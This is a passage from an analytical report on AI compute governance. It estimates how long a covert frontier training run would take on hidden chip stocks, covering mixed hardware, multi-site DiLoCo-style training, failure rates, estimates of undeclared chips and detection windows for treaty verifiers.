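Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *HAPMoE*, trained mixture-of-experts models on several clusters, including one that combined 16 of Nvidia's H800s with 16 Chinese chips, Huawei's 910Bs. On that cluster, dividing the work evenly gave 62 percent of the throughput of their uneven plan. They also report that each step took 2.3 times as long, which is inconsistent with the first figure because it would mean 43 percent. Either way, the loss is close to what the bounds predict, which is that equal shares on this cluster should give 44 to 55 percent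 of the summed peak speeds, depending on the version of the 910B.

This test compares two plans, so it doesn't show how close the better one came to the sum. The experiments in the next table allow that comparison. The last column divides the mixed run's speed by the combined speed of the same chips in separate runs, one for each chip type.

| Experiment | Chips | Share of the combined separate speeds |
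|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 128 AMD, 640 unnamed | 92% |
| Tang and colleagues, three types | 768 unnamed | 90%, or 109% with a larger batch |
| Tang and colleagues, four types | 1,024 unnamed | 77%, or 104% with a larger batch |
| Hu and colleagues | 8 Nvidia H200, 8 AMD MI325X | 98 to 99.5% |

The figures for Hu and colleagues rest on the assumption that their published percentages refer to speed per chip. Their two chip types trained at almost the same speed, so the test provides little evidence about balancing work between fast and slow chips. It mainly shows that connecting chips from different makers need not slow training much.

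Tang and colleagues' results depend on the batch size. The lower figures come from keeping the batch at 2 million tokens while adding chips. This would slow identical chips too, so mixing causes only part of the shortfall.

Results above 100 percent are possible because the comparison uses the speed each type reached alone, not its rated peak. Early pipeline stages store more activations than late ones, so Tang and colleagues put the chips with the most memory in the early stages. The other chips then didn't have to repeat calculations to save memory. Even on 1,408 chips of two types whose speeds when run alone differed by only 5 percent, a uniform plan took 26 percent longer per step than one that allowed for their different memory sizes.

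Giving each generation the operations it does best can have a similar effect. *HeterMoE* (2025) describes a mixture-of-experts test on two Nvidia A40s and two older V100s. The V100 is poor at attention but about as fast as the A40 at the experts' calculations. Together, the four chips averaged 95 percent of the speed of four A40s, about 20 percent more than their separate speeds would suggest. The test was very small, and some of the gain may come from the software, since the unmixed groups used a different system.

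The experiments showed little effect on model quality. Yu and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter model for 2,000 steps on two versions of the 910B, and its prediction error was within about 0.1 percent of that of comparison runs. Hu and colleagues' error curves closely overlapped over 500 steps. Tang and colleagues compared each type of chip separately with an A100 for 300 steps, rather than testing a mixed run, and found average differences of 0.4 to 1.2 percent.

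These tests were too short to rule out a problem that builds up slowly. The run in the network example has about 694,000 steps, so even 2,000 steps cover only 0.3 percent of it. Rahman still concludes from other published work that mixing hardware doesn't have to make a model worse, including in asynchronous training across several sites.

The experiments also used far fewer chips than the reference case. Tang and colleagues' largest used 2,432, a fortieth of the reference stock of 100,000 H100s. All of them had lower peak performance than an A100, so together they amounted to less than 770 H100-equivalents, under 1 percent of the reference stock. Fan and colleagues warn that larger clusters may have more network congestion and failures than their tests covered.

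If the example stock reached 77 to 100 percent of its summed speed, the run would take 146 to 188 days. A verifier should use the full summed speed for the early end of the range, since several teams have come close to it on small clusters. The 221-day figure for equal shares would be a reasonable forecast only if the owner could not adapt the standard software.

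## What happens when the chips are split between distant sites?

A party that can't hide or power 100,000 chips in one place could divide them among several sites. How much longer the run takes depends mainly on the connections between them. A few large data centers joined by dedicated optical fibre can train almost as fast as a single cluster. Hundreds of small sites on ordinary internet connections can't exchange gradients at every step, so they need training methods that communicate less often. With these methods, the model usually learns less from each operation.

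### A few large sites joined by fibre

Suppose the owner divides the reference stock equally among five sites. One copy of the 2-trillion-parameter model in the earlier network example takes 400 chips, so each site can hold 50 whole copies, and only gradients have to travel between sites. Each site first adds up the gradients from its own copies, which gives 4 terabytes of 16-bit numbers. The sites then combine their totals around a ring, as chips do within a site. According to the formula that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph derive, each site receives 2 × 4/5 × 4 = 6.4 terabytes, or about 51 terabits, per step.

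The computation in each step takes 18.2 seconds. The table shows the worst case, in which every chip waits until the exchange is over.

| Data each site can receive | Exchange | Run |
|---|---|---|
| 51 terabits per second | 1.0 s | 154 days |
| 10 terabits per second | 5.1 s | 187 days |
| 1 terabit per second | 51 s | 558 days |
| 100 gigabits per second | 512 s | Almost 12 years |

Even the fastest connection in the table needs no unusual equipment. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* (2025) assumes standard hardware that sends 64 channels of 800 gigabits per second through one pair of fibres, which also comes to 51 terabits per second. Distance adds little time to each step. A signal covers a kilometre of fibre in 5 microseconds, so a trip around a 4,800-kilometre ring takes 24 milliseconds, about a thousandth of a step.

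Epoch AI worked through a much larger case, with 23 data centers in the eastern United States using 10 gigawatts in total. Each would stand near a gas power plant with spare capacity. Their 3.7 million chips could perform 5e28 FLOP, a hundred times the reference case, in about 100 days at 30 percent utilization. The hypothetical model has 72 trillion parameters, 4 trillion of them active for each token, and trains on 2,000 trillion tokens. With 1.1 billion tokens per batch, the run has about 1.8 million steps of just under five seconds each. The gradients for all 72 trillion parameters cross the network at every step. At 6 petabits (6,000 terabits) per second between neighbouring sites, the exchange takes about 220 milliseconds.

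The run would therefore last at most 5 percent longer than on a single site, and less if some of the exchange overlapped with computation. Epoch AI set the 5 percent limit as a target and chose the bandwidth to meet it. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of building the data centers.

The estimate is sensitive to batch size, which Epoch AI extrapolated from published experiments. If the useful batch were only 63 million tokens, the largest that DeepSeek-V3 used, the sites would have to exchange gradients about 17 times as often. On the same network, waiting for these exchanges would make the run about 80 percent longer.

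Companies have started to train across sites but have disclosed little about the effect on speed. According to Epoch AI, Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several nearby buildings, and Nvidia tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart in May 2025. Microsoft has described a network for training across several of its cloud regions, and OpenAI had to use several clusters for GPT-4.5. Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer single large campuses while they can get enough power, because long links require more engineering work and add places where a run can fail. The 5 percent figure doesn't include those failures.

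In the reference case, a 5 percent delay lengthens the run to about 154 days. The delay is all waiting time. The sites combine their gradients at every step, as a single cluster would, so learning efficiency, S, stays at 1. A verifier who finds several large sites linked by fast fibre should treat them as one stock of chips.

### Methods that communicate less often

Exchanging gradients at every step is impractical over ordinary internet connections. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that at a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second, a single exchange for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 would take eight days, and the whole run about 5,000 years.

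The basic remedy is local SGD, which Stich described in 2018. SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, is the standard method of training by many small corrections. In local SGD, each site trains its own copy of the model on different text for H steps, and then the sites average their weights. This cuts communication by a factor of H, but the copies drift apart between exchanges. Rahman compares the model's error to the height of a landscape, with training as a walk downhill. If two copies end up in parallel valleys, their average may be on the hill between them, where the error is higher.

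DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication", adapted this idea to language models in 2023. It changes what happens at the exchange. The sites calculate how far each copy has moved since the last one and average the results:

average change = average over all copies of (old weights − new weights)

A second optimizer then treats this average as if it were a gradient and updates the shared weights. It uses momentum, so each update also carries forward part of the previous ones. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) recounts that this produced much better models than plain averaging in the original experiments.

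Epoch AI reports that the DiLoCo researchers left up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of performance. In the five-site example, exchanging every 100 steps over the slowest connection in the table would take up about eight and a half minutes of every 39. The run would last 187 days instead of almost 12 years, plus any extra training needed to make up for the lost performance.

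That loss grows with the number of copies. Citing a 2025 study of how DiLoCo scales, Epoch AI estimates that going from one copy to eight has the same effect as dividing the training computation by 1.5. Making up for that loss would lengthen the reference run from 146 days to 219.

Streaming DiLoCo, from 2025, mainly reduces waiting. The original DiLoCo sends all the weights at once, so the connection is idle most of the time and then overloaded. Streaming DiLoCo divides the weights into fragments and exchanges them at different steps. The chips keep training while a fragment is in transit and insert the combined version a few steps later. Douillard and colleagues report that a short delay changes quality very little. According to Epoch AI, streaming combined with DiLoCo's infrequent exchanges and 4-bit numbers needs about a hundredth of the bandwidth that exchanging at every step would.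 All the sites still have to keep the same pace, so one slow or broken site can hold up the others.

### Decoupled DiLoCo

The 2026 version removes that requirement. Each group of chips, called a learner, trains at its own speed and sends fragments of its weights to a central program. The program updates the shared model once a minimum number of learners have sent fragments. In most tests, the minimum was one, but the program waited briefly so that others could be included. It counts updates more heavily from learners that have processed more text, and a learner that fails can catch up later from the shared model.

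Douillard and colleagues tested the method with eight learners on dense models of 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters and on mixture-of-experts models with up to 3.8 billion active parameters. These tests also used streamed fragments, so they are also evidence about Streaming DiLoCo at those sizes. A 5-billion-parameter model trained with the method on a trillion tokens averaged 69.8 percent on text benchmarks, versus 70.1 for conventional training. On image benchmarks it averaged 58.8, versus 58.7.

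These results look much better than a 1.5-fold loss of computation would produce. In the same paper, 2-billion-parameter models averaged about 55 on text benchmarks after 26 billion tokens and about 60 after 128 billion. If scores rise steadily with the logarithm of the amount of text, a 1.5-fold loss would lower the average by a little over one point, rather than the 0.3 observed. But benchmark averages vary by a few tenths of a point by chance, and a larger model trained on more text may lose fewer points for the same loss of computation. The new method of merging weights may also have reduced the penalty, which appears to shrink as models grow.

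Splitting the chips into independent groups can even save time when hardware often fails. Douillard and colleagues simulated 1.2 million chips that each failed once a year on average, nearly six times Meta's failure rate for Llama. Split into eight groups, the chips spent 88 percent of their available time on useful work, compared with 58 percent in a conventional run that could continue on the remaining chips after a failure. As a rule of thumb, a system with eight groups loses about as much time to failures as a conventional one with an eighth of the chips.

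If the reference stock were divided into eight groups, each failure would stop an eighth of the chips instead of all of them, and the 7,000 ten-minute restarts would delay the run by about 6 days rather than 49. The divided run would therefore finish earlier if quality also held up at that size. However, the largest of these models has 9 billion parameters, and the network example has 2 trillion.

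The method also works when sites have different chips. In a test on two generations of Google's TPU, the slowest learners were 18 percent slower than the fastest, and the researchers added further random variation in speed. When every learner had to wait for the rest, 84 percent of chip time was useful. Removing that requirement raised the figure to 100 percent, with almost the same benchmark scores. Without the short extra wait, however, the average text score fell from 55 to 51.

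In a larger demonstration, Google DeepMind (2026) trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four U.S. regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Sending the model's 16-bit gradients at every step would have taken about one to two and a half minutes each time.

### Waiting and drifting apart

Two separate losses lengthen a run over slow connections. While the sites wait for each other, their chips do nothing. When the copies drift apart, the chips keep working at full speed, but part of the work doesn't improve the combined model. Ignoring all other losses:

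run time = ideal time / (share of time spent computing × S)

Taking more steps between exchanges reduces waiting but lets the sites' weights drift further apart. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* makes this tradeoff adjustable by letting the sites mix their weights approximately while they train. In tests on models of up to a billion parameters, the chips spent much more time computing than with ordinary DiLoCo, and training progress was comparable.

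Developers can directly measure how long chips wait while sites exchange data. In INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model trained with DiLoCo, each site computed for 38 minutes and then spent 8.3 minutes on the exchange, so it computed 82 percent of the time. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports 20 minutes of computation and 70 seconds of communication, which means computing 94.5 percent of the time. At those rates, waiting alone would lengthen the reference case to 178 and 155 days, respectively.

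Covenant-72B is the largest public training run over the internet. The model has 72 billion parameters and trained on 1.1 trillion tokens. Up to 20 participants contributed to each update. Each had at least eight Nvidia B200 chips and could join or leave during the run. For every 4,096 weights, each participant sent only the 64 largest changes, in 2-bit form, and added the unsent remainder to its next update. This made the messages more than 146 times smaller. Based on the published batch sizes and an average of 16.9 contributors, the run had about 5,500 rounds and would have taken about 80 days without interruptions.

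The reported 70 seconds seems too short for the connections described. With these settings, each participant's update is about 2 gigabytes, so downloading the other 19 at the stated limit of 500 megabits per second would take about ten minutes. At that speed, the chips would have been computing only about two-thirds of the time. A link about nine times faster would fit the reported time, so "megabits" may be a mistake for "megabytes".

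Learning efficiency is harder to measure, because it requires training the same model on the same text in a single cluster. Nobody did this for Covenant-72B. Lidin and colleagues instead compare it with Meta's older LLaMA-2-70B, which trained on almost twice as many tokens. Covenant-72B scored higher on a broad test of knowledge (67.1 against 65.6) and lower on a test of everyday reasoning (80.6 against 84.3). Rahman takes the overall result as support for his model of distributed training, which seems too strong a conclusion. The two models used different data, and Covenant-72B's final phase included instruction and mathematics texts that may have raised its scores. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fully controlled.

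### The distance to the frontier

Covenant-72B took about 4.8e23 FLOP, which is half the draft treaty's Strict Threshold and about a thousandth of the reference case. The other large internet runs were no bigger. Epoch AI found that the computation used in internet runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier models. If both trends held, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch doubts that they will catch up this decade, mainly because volunteers and small companies are unlikely to gather enough chips. That reason doesn't apply to a government with a hidden stock, which already has the chips.

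Researchers disagree about whether the connections between sites would limit training instead. Epoch AI thinks that several bandwidth-saving methods could be combined and that frontier-scale training over the internet is probably feasible. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, Ege Erdil calls it almost impossible on a network of ordinary computers, because the internet is too slow and unreliable, but thinks it might work across several small data centers. No public run is large enough to settle the question.

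Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across sites than pre-training, because most of the work is generating answers, which sites can do without exchanging gradients. Epoch AI describes INTELLECT-2, a 2025 project that trained a 32-billion-parameter model on answers generated by more than 800 machines. Generating these answers took four times as much computation as updating the weights. Splitting the stock of chips would therefore lengthen pre-training much more than reinforcement learning.

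### Estimating the penalty for many small sites

Rahman's 2026 model estimates how much learning survives when a developer trains across many small sites. It multiplies up to four factors:

S = interval factor × compression factor × copies factor × pipeline factor

The interval factor is 1 − α × log₁₀(H), where H is the number of steps between exchanges and α gets smaller as models get larger. For a 250-billion-parameter model that exchanges updates every 50 steps, α is about 0.05 and the factor is 0.91. The compression factor is 0.99, based on Covenant-72B. The copies factor usually matters most and ranges from 0.15 to 0.90. The pipeline factor applies only when several sites share one copy of the model and have to send compressed activations to each other.

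Overall efficiency is about 0.80 with two sites, 0.26 with about a hundred and 0.15 with about six hundred. Rahman estimates a higher efficiency, 0.39 to 0.42, with thousands of sites, because in the largest cases the sites share copies of the model. On more conservative assumptions about compressed activations, dividing the model into eight stages would give a pipeline factor of only 0.56.

A simpler rule gives a smaller penalty for hundreds of sites. Epoch AI extrapolates from a 1.5-fold penalty for going from one to eight copies to a sixfold penalty for 10,000. By the same rule, S would be about 0.41 for a hundred copies and 0.29 for six hundred. The two estimates draw on some of the same experiments, but they differ by almost a factor of two at six hundred sites.

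Both are long extrapolations. Rahman fitted the main factors to models of at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies, then applied them to models 10 to 300 times larger and to as many as 250 times more copies. He also made assumptions that favour the developer, such as enough fresh text for the whole run and updates that always arrive on time. Better methods could raise the efficiency. Results for Decoupled DiLoCo suggest that the efficiency loss at eight copies may already be smaller than older experiments implied.

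With S between 0.15 and 0.80, the reference case would take 183 to 975 days, not counting time spent waiting. The 183-day figure comes from only two sites, so chips spread across hundreds of sites would probably take much longer. If every site held 16 H100s, the most the draft treaty allows without registration, 100,000 chips would need 6,250 sites. Epoch AI's rule gives about 800 days for that many copies, and Rahman's estimate for sites that share copies gives about a year.

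Small sites also have too little memory for a large model. The developer may have to train a smaller one on far more text than is ideal, which wastes computation that S doesn't include. For a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B, Rahman estimates that the resulting model would only match a well-proportioned one trained with about a third of the computation. He considers this adjustment too pessimistic when the imbalance is modest, since companies often train small models for longer on purpose to make them cheaper to use. The wasted computation doesn't affect how soon a run crosses a legal threshold, but it could greatly delay a particular capability.

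### Countermeasures

Rahman concludes that sites too small to register could together exceed every computing threshold in current law or in the draft treaty. His first remedy is to count memory as well as speed. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) adopts this change, so clusters with more than 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory, the amount in 16 H100s, would also have to register. Unregistered sites could then hold only smaller models or smaller parts of one. MIRI expects an evader to need five times as many sites and nearly twice the money. Rahman's later paper estimates the added cost at about 50 percent for a run of 1e25 FLOP.

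He also recommends a register of chips, along with location checks. Each chip would answer signals from servers at known places, and because no signal travels faster than light, the delay would show the maximum distance between the chip and each server. Current chips lack this feature and most can't have it added later, so the checks would do little about a hidden stock of older chips.

Whistleblower programs work on existing hardware. Rahman suggests following the American securities regulator, which pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the resulting penalty. Installing and maintaining a network of many sites takes more people than a single data center does, so more people could report it. He expects whistleblower programs to work well against companies but poorly against governments, whose staff are harder for a foreign program to reach. Investigators could also look for large chip purchases.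 He advises against limiting internet speeds, which would burden everyone else, and against relying on traffic monitoring, which he rates as very ineffective.

A challenge inspection of a single site could expose a network, but closing that site might not end the run, because with Decoupled DiLoCo the other learners continue. If inspectors shut down one of eight equal sites halfway through the reference case, the remaining seven would finish only about ten days later than planned. Rahman therefore recommends inspecting all the suspected sites in a coordinated operation instead of one after another.

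## How long would a covert run take on a given stock?

A hidden stock could have slow links, old chips, frequent failures and several distant sites at the same time. Each of these slows the run, but multiplying the slowdowns would overstate its length, because some of them count the same lost time. A verifier has to correct for this overlap before using the number of hidden chips to estimate a range of finish dates.

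### Which penalties multiply

The duration formula multiplies utilization, effective training time and learning efficiency together. Penalties that affect the same factor need more care to combine.

Slow networks and distant sites both make chips wait for data, so their delays add within each step. The 2-trillion-parameter model in the earlier network example computes for 18.2 seconds per step on 100,000 H100s. Cutting the bandwidth between servers to a tenth adds 3.7 seconds, and linking five sites at 1 terabit per second adds 51 seconds. The run then takes about 590 days. Multiplying the two slowdowns would overestimate it at about 670 days.

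A utilization figure measured on a slow network already includes the time chips spend waiting for data, so a verifier using one shouldn't add a network penalty. Low-communication training avoids most of the waiting between sites but makes learning less efficient, so an estimate should include either a long exchange at every step or a low value of S, but not both.

A verifier can make the same mistake with mixed chips. In the earlier mixture of H100s and A100s, dividing the work equally lengthened the reference case to 221 days, which is equivalent to utilization falling from 40 to 26 percent of the combined peak. A verifier who used 26 percent and then also applied the penalty for mixed chips would count the slowdown twice and get 336 days.

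With ten-minute restarts after failures, the reference run takes 195 days on a single site and about 229 days when the stock is split into eight independent groups. Applying the 1.5-fold penalty for eight groups to the single-site total would give 293 days, which is too high because a divided stock loses much less time to failures.

### How many chips might escape monitoring

A member of MIRI's Technical Governance Team guesses in *Preventing covert ASI development in countries within our agreement* (2025) that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring, though he says nobody knows the real number. He expects this hidden stock to shrink as chips wear out, but knows of no good estimate of how long that takes.

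AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to a scenario of rapid AI progress, implies that the world had about 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025. The guess therefore ranges from 0.1 to 5 percent of the world's stock at about that time.

The closest thing to a measurement is an estimate of chip smuggling. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. Indictments and press investigations alone account for nearly 300,000. The median is above the top of the MIRI range, but these chips evaded American export controls, not treaty inspectors. China could declare them under an agreement, and inspectors might find many of the undeclared ones in ordinary data centers.

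The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that a government could hide more. A reader's comment on its post *Plan A* (2026) quotes the group's estimate that a competent Chinese effort, begun a year before a deal, could divert 0.1 to 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power. The median was 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance of detection. That amount is within the range only if the world total is at least 107 million, so the estimate must refer to a much larger world stock than that of early 2025.

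The two estimates are closer as shares of the total than as numbers of chips. But the total is growing fast. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, four times the top of the MIRI range. If the hidden share stays the same, the hidden stock will grow with each year that an agreement is delayed. The calculations below use a range of 10,000 to 500,000, though the upper end may already be too low.

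### Low, central and high estimates

The next table gives three sets of assumptions. "Low" means a short run, which is the dangerous case for a verifier.

| Assumption | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilization, as a share of the 16-bit peak | 55% | 35% | 20% |
| Restart after each failure | 1 minute | 10 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Chips that stop together | Up to 100,000 | Up to 100,000 | An eighth of the stock |
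| Learning efficiency | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |

In the low case, an excellent team trains the model at a single site. In the central case, utilization is slightly lower than Meta measured while training Llama 3.1 405B, because the stock is larger. In the high case, a less experienced team uses low-communication training across eight distant sites.

All three cases use Meta's rate of one failure per 50,000 chip-hours. If n chips stop together and each restart takes R hours, the earlier formula for effective training time becomes:

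E = 1 / (1 + n × R / 50,000)

In the central case on 100,000 chips, E is 0.75. This value leaves out work repeated after a failure, which is small if the software saves its progress often.

The following table shows the results in days, in the order low, central, high.

| Chip stock | 2.1e25 FLOP | 3.8e25 FLOP | 5e26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | 45, 73, 187 | 81, 131, 338 | 1,067, 1,728, 4,443 |
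| 100,000 H100-equivalents | 4.6, 9.4, 21 | 8.4, 17, 38 | 110, 223, 494 |
| 500,000 H100-equivalents | 0.9, 1.9, 6.0 | 1.7, 3.4, 11 | 22, 45, 143 |

With 100,000 chips, the central estimate for the reference case is 223 days, about 50 percent longer than the ideal 146. The high estimate is 4.5 times the low one, but estimates vary much more across the table's rows and columns.

A run the size of GPT-4's or Llama 3.1 405B's would be very hard to interrupt on a large stock. With 100,000 chips, either would finish within six weeks even under the high assumptions. With 500,000, the central estimates are two to three days, less than the roughly six days the draft treaty allows for providing an explanation and opening a site. With 10,000 chips, the reference case would take almost three years under the low assumptions and twelve years under the high ones. Over that long, permanent chip losses,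 which the table excludes, could prevent the run from finishing.

The figures for 500,000 chips hold only if the owner divides the chips into independent groups. Otherwise, the central estimate for the reference case would be 89 days instead of 45.

A run could finish faster than the low estimates. The 65 percent utilization suggested earlier for a dense model in 8-bit arithmetic would cut the low estimate for the reference case on 100,000 chips from 110 to 93 days. With 1.5 million H100-equivalents, the central estimate for the same run would be 15 days.

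### Which inputs matter most

The earlier method of combining errors on a logarithmic scale can also rank the inputs. This assumes that each range in the next table has a 90 percent chance of containing the true value and that the errors are independent. Each input's error factor is the square root of the ratio of the top of its range to the bottom. For the chip stock, this is √50, or about 7.

| Input | Range | Ratio | Share of the squared error | Combined factor if known exactly |
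|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip stock | 10,000 to 500,000 | 50 | 57% | 5.5 |
| Required FLOP | 2.1e25 to 5e26 | 24 | 37% | 7.8 |
| Utilization | 20 to 55% | 2.8 | 4% | 12.8 |
| Effective training time | 50 to 100% | 2 | 2% | 13.1 |
| Learning efficiency | 67 to 100% | 1.5 | Under 1% | 13.3 |

With every input at the midpoint of its range, the run takes 89 days. The combined error is a factor of about 13 in either direction, so the 90 percent range is from about a week to more than three years, which is too wide to be much use for planning inspections.

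Better engineering data would hardly help, since perfect knowledge of utilization would lower the factor from 13.5 to 12.8. Learning the size of the stock would lower it to 5.5, and learning both that and the required FLOP would lower it to 1.9. Intelligence agencies that want to know when a run would end should therefore first count the chips, then find out what the owner intends to train.

The errors are probably not independent, because an owner with 10,000 chips is unlikely to plan a run that takes a decade, and one with 500,000 has little reason to stop at the size of GPT-4. If the logarithms of stock and run size had a correlation of 0.5, the combined factor would fall to about 6.8 and the range would be 13 to 600 days, but the ranking would stay the same.

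The ranking changes if the chips could be spread across hundreds of small sites. Rahman's estimates of learning efficiency go down to 0.15, and a range of 0.15 to 1 would put learning efficiency third, ahead of utilization.

The required FLOP also depends on when the run begins. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, cites estimates that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. For a capability that takes 5e26 FLOP today, the requirement would fall to 2.1e25 FLOP in just under three years at the slowest rate and in about nine months at the fastest. Software progress can therefore move a project from the right-hand column of the table to the left-hand one without any more chips.

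### How long a developer would let a run last

The table contains runs of several years, but a developer might never start one, because a later run can use better chips and methods and perhaps a larger budget. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) uses this reasoning to derive a formula for the longest run worth doing.

Suppose a developer wants the best possible model by a fixed deadline and has to decide when to start. Let gH be the continuous growth rate of hardware efficiency (computation per dollar), gS that of software efficiency and gI that of spending. If the run starts at time s and lasts until the deadline, L years later, the computation it provides, adjusted for better methods, is proportional to:

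e^((gH + gS + gI) × s) × L

Starting a little later makes each day of training more productive but leaves fewer days. The gain per year of delay is gH + gS + gI, as a proportion of the total, and the loss is 1/L. The best length, T, is where the two are equal:

T = 1 / (gH + gS + gI)

The growth rates have to be natural logarithms of the yearly multiples. If software efficiency triples each year, gS is ln 3, or about 1.10. The table reproduces three published results, with the logarithms in brackets.

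| Estimate | Hardware per year | Software per year | Spending per year | Sum | Longest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2025 | 1.35× (0.30) | 3× (1.10) | Left out | 1.40 | 8.6 months |
| Rahman, current rates | 1.37× (0.31) | 3× (1.10) | 3.5× (1.25) | 2.67 | 4.5 months |
| Rahman, under a treaty | 1.06× (0.06) | 1.5× (0.41) | 1.03× (0.03) | 0.49 | 740 days |

Adding the treaty percentages directly, as 0.06 + 0.50 + 0.03, would give 619 days instead of 740.

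Epoch AI left out spending because a developer whose budget grows can buy more chips and add them during a run. Its range for the longest run, 6.1 to 14.2 months, reflects uncertainty about how fast hardware and software improve. But leaving out spending completely probably makes the limit too long. In a 2026 addition to their article, Sevilla and colleagues worked out the limit for a developer that can add chips during a run but has to keep the training method it started with. Chips bought later must also use the old method, so a growing budget still favours shorter runs. With Epoch AI's rates for hardware and software and Rahman's for spending, their equation gives a limit of about 6.4 months.

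Rahman chose the growth rates for the treaty case after corresponding with Scher and colleagues. Their draft aims to stop progress entirely, but he considers a partial slowdown more realistic. Software accounts for more than four-fifths of the total growth rate in this case, so the 740-day limit depends mostly on how well governments could restrict research. The limit would be about ten months if secret research still tripled efficiency each year, and more than eleven years if software stopped improving.

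The next table shows which estimates exceed these limits. Each cell gives the longest limit that the run exceeds, so a run marked 8.6 months also exceeds the 4.5-month limit.

| Run and stock | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1e25 FLOP on 10,000 chips | None | None | 4.5 months |
| 3.8e25 FLOP on 10,000 chips | None | None | 8.6 months |
| 5e26 FLOP on 10,000 chips | 740 days | 740 days | 740 days |
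| 5e26 FLOP on 100,000 chips | None | 4.5 months | 8.6 months |
| 5e26 FLOP on 500,000 chips | None | None | 4.5 months |
| All other combinations | None | None | None |

A commercial developer today would probably not start the reference case on 10,000 chips, and might hesitate to start it on 100,000. Under a treaty that slowed progress to Rahman's rates, only the 10,000-chip run would take too long.

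### Do developers behave this way?

Training runs have lengthened by a factor of about 1.4 a year, according to Epoch AI's analysis of 38 large language models released since 2020, each among the five largest when it came out. On that trend, runs would reach the 8.6-month limit around May 2027, with a 90 percent range from August 2025 to September 2029. Longer runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training computation since 2018, so once runs reach the limit, developers would need to add chips faster to sustain the same growth.

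This trend doesn't show that developers choose run lengths by the formula. *Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"*, from a 2023 student project mentored by Epoch AI, tested the idea on 95 past runs and found that it described developers' decisions poorly. If developers timed their runs to get the best hardware, they would use recent chips. The average run used a chip that had come out 2.54 years earlier, which roughly halved the computation per dollar. Even in the larger runs, the chips averaged three years old.

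The model also implies a tradeoff between long runs and efficient hardware, but the data showed no such relationship. Longer runs provided more computation per dollar, which suggests many developers could have gained by training longer. This second finding is weaker than it looks because the study defined computation per dollar as the chip's efficiency multiplied by the length of the run.

Two of the model's assumptions help explain the poor fit. New chips arrive in jumps every year or two, so most runs are too short for a delayed start to bring better hardware. A company can also reuse or rent out its chips after a run, whereas the model treats the entire purchase price as a cost of that run. Members of EleutherAI, an open research group, told the project that progress was too unpredictable to plan around.

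More recent evidence also suggests that developers don't wait for the newest chips. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, found that older chip generations have stayed in use for frontier training for roughly four years. In December 2025, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters still relied mainly on chips from the H100's generation.

The formula could still give a reasonable upper limit even if nobody uses it. The longest run in the student project's data lasted 180 days, which exceeded the shortest limit the project tested, 5.4 months, but none of the others. In a comment on *Empirical Evidence Against “The Longest Training Run”*, a member of Epoch AI agreed that other considerations affect how long developers train but still called the argument a compelling upper bound. The central estimate for the reference case on 100,000 chips, 223 days, is longer than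 any run in the student project's data.

### The limit for a hidden stock

Most of the differences between a treaty violator and a company favour longer runs. The owner of a fixed stock can't get better chips by waiting, even if hardware and budgets grow quickly elsewhere. Only software can improve, so the hardware and budget terms, gH and gI, drop out of the formula and the limit on run length becomes 1/gS. At Rahman's treaty rate of 50 percent a year, the limit is 901 days instead of 740. If secret research kept improving software at today's rate of threefold a year, it would be 332 days.

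Exceeding the limit wouldn't make a capability unreachable. If a run would take L₀ years with today's methods and the owner waits w years before starting, the total time is:

w + L₀ × e^(−gS × w)

The owner finishes soonest by waiting to start until the run would take 1/gS. By the central estimate, the reference case takes 1,728 days on 10,000 chips if it starts immediately. With software progress of 50 percent a year, the best plan is to wait 587 days and train for 901, for a total of 1,488. If software efficiency tripled each year, the owner would wait 548 days and train for 332, for a total of about 880, roughly half the original time. During the wait, which is more than half of those 880 days, a verifier would have no training run to detect. The owner would still need someone to discover the better methods, and secret research might use some of the hidden chips.

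However, Rahman points out that the chance of detection grows the longer a run lasts, which should make violators prefer shorter runs. They could generally save time by using more hardware, though this would make them easier to find. The owner of a fixed stock doesn't have that option.

A constant risk of discovery fits easily into the formula. If λ is the yearly rate at which verifiers find such runs, and discovery costs the owner everything, the length that gives the most expected computation is:

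T = 1 / (gS + λ)

If the chance of discovery within a year is even, λ is 0.69, and with software progress of 50 percent a year the best run length falls from 901 to 332 days. A violator who only wants the best model available might stop there, but one who needs 5e26 FLOP could not, because on 10,000 chips the run would be only about a fifth complete.

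## Which utilization figure should a detection window assume?

A verifier who knows the size of the stock and the run still has to choose a finish date to plan around. Governments can stop a covert run only if:

time to detect + time to confirm + time to respond < shortest plausible run

For a given chip stock and run size, the shortest plausible run depends mostly on the utilization the verifier assumes. A high figure gives a short detection window, which requires frequent and expensive monitoring. Assuming less utilization lengthens the window and makes monitoring cheaper, but a capable violator could then finish before the window closes.

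### What each assumption costs

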